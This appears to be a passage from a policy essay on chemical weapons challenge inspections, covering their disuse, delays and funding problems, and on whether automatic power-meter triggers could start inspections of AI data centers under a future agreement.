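By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop of 28 experts that year and gives several reasons for caution about making a request. A request is a political act, it may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. In the workshop's fictional case, part of the evidence came from a factory worker who had talked to a visiting doctor. A government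 that learned which factory was under suspicion might well look for the worker.

The accuser also can't count on getting proof. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more. Tucker thought an inspection was unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, though it might reveal a pattern of anomalies. The accuser could easily go through the diplomatic trouble and gain nothing.

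States also had less confrontational options. According to Mathews, the American delegation told the convention's first review conference in 2003 that it had used informal consultations on numerous occasions, "often with great success". At the same conference, Britain said that it wouldn't wait for consultations if a case was urgent, while China and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted challenge inspections to be a last resort. The treaty lets a state request an inspection without consulting first, but many members would have accused a state of acting too soon if it did.

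The most serious cases went through other channels. The OPCW has investigated the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals through ad hoc missions in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack of April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

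A requested inspection might not start on time. As of May 2025, 51 member states hadn't told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously slow its response. In the workshop's fictional case, the organisation needed to send 30 inspectors, but the only two airlines could each carry ten per day and no charter aircraft were available. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW's head warned in October 2026 that it might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, hadn't paid their dues on time.

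The unused right may still have deterred some violations, though nobody can observe the ones it prevented. It didn't deter Syria, where inspectors confirmed in May 2026 that the former government had hidden dozens of chemical munitions from them. Some officials already worried in 2002 that the right would lose credibility unless someone used it soon.

### Letting a sensor make the request

*The CWC challenge inspection scheme* notes that only a state can request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW can't start one on its own suspicion. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want for AI would remove that limit.

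The worry that nobody will accuse a state with a powerful patron fits Syria, which Russia supported. But Russia couldn't have stopped an inspection without the votes of 30 other members of the chemical weapons treaty's Executive Council. Its influence must have come from its ability to retaliate against the accuser or to block any later punishment in the UN Security Council. An automatic trigger would help with the threat of retaliation, because no government would have to make the accusation, but it wouldn't stop Russia from blocking punishment.

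The trigger for a visit would have to be simple enough for everyone to check. For example, inspectors might visit whenever both meters at a site had been silent for six hours without notice. At the illustrative failure rates used earlier, 250 honest sites with two meters each would have about ten meter failures a month, too many for a small inspectorate to visit. If inspectors visited only when both meters failed, they would make about one visit a year if faults were independent, but about thirty if half of each meter's faults also silenced the other.

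States would argue during the negotiations about the threshold for triggering an inspection, as Washington and Moscow did over the number of test-ban inspections in 1963. Later, an accused state could claim that the meter was defective, a rival had sabotaged it, or the inspectorate had changed the software. A rival's intelligence service might in fact want to cause an anomaly to get inspectors into a data center. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers.

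Simple triggers for an inspection would be easier to defend than complex ones. Everyone can see that a signal is missing, but states could argue at length over whether a program was right to flag a power reading as "unusual". The agreement could also borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, so that an inspection would go ahead during a dispute unless a large majority voted to stop it. The host could still refuse entry, and the other governments would then have to decide whether to punish it.
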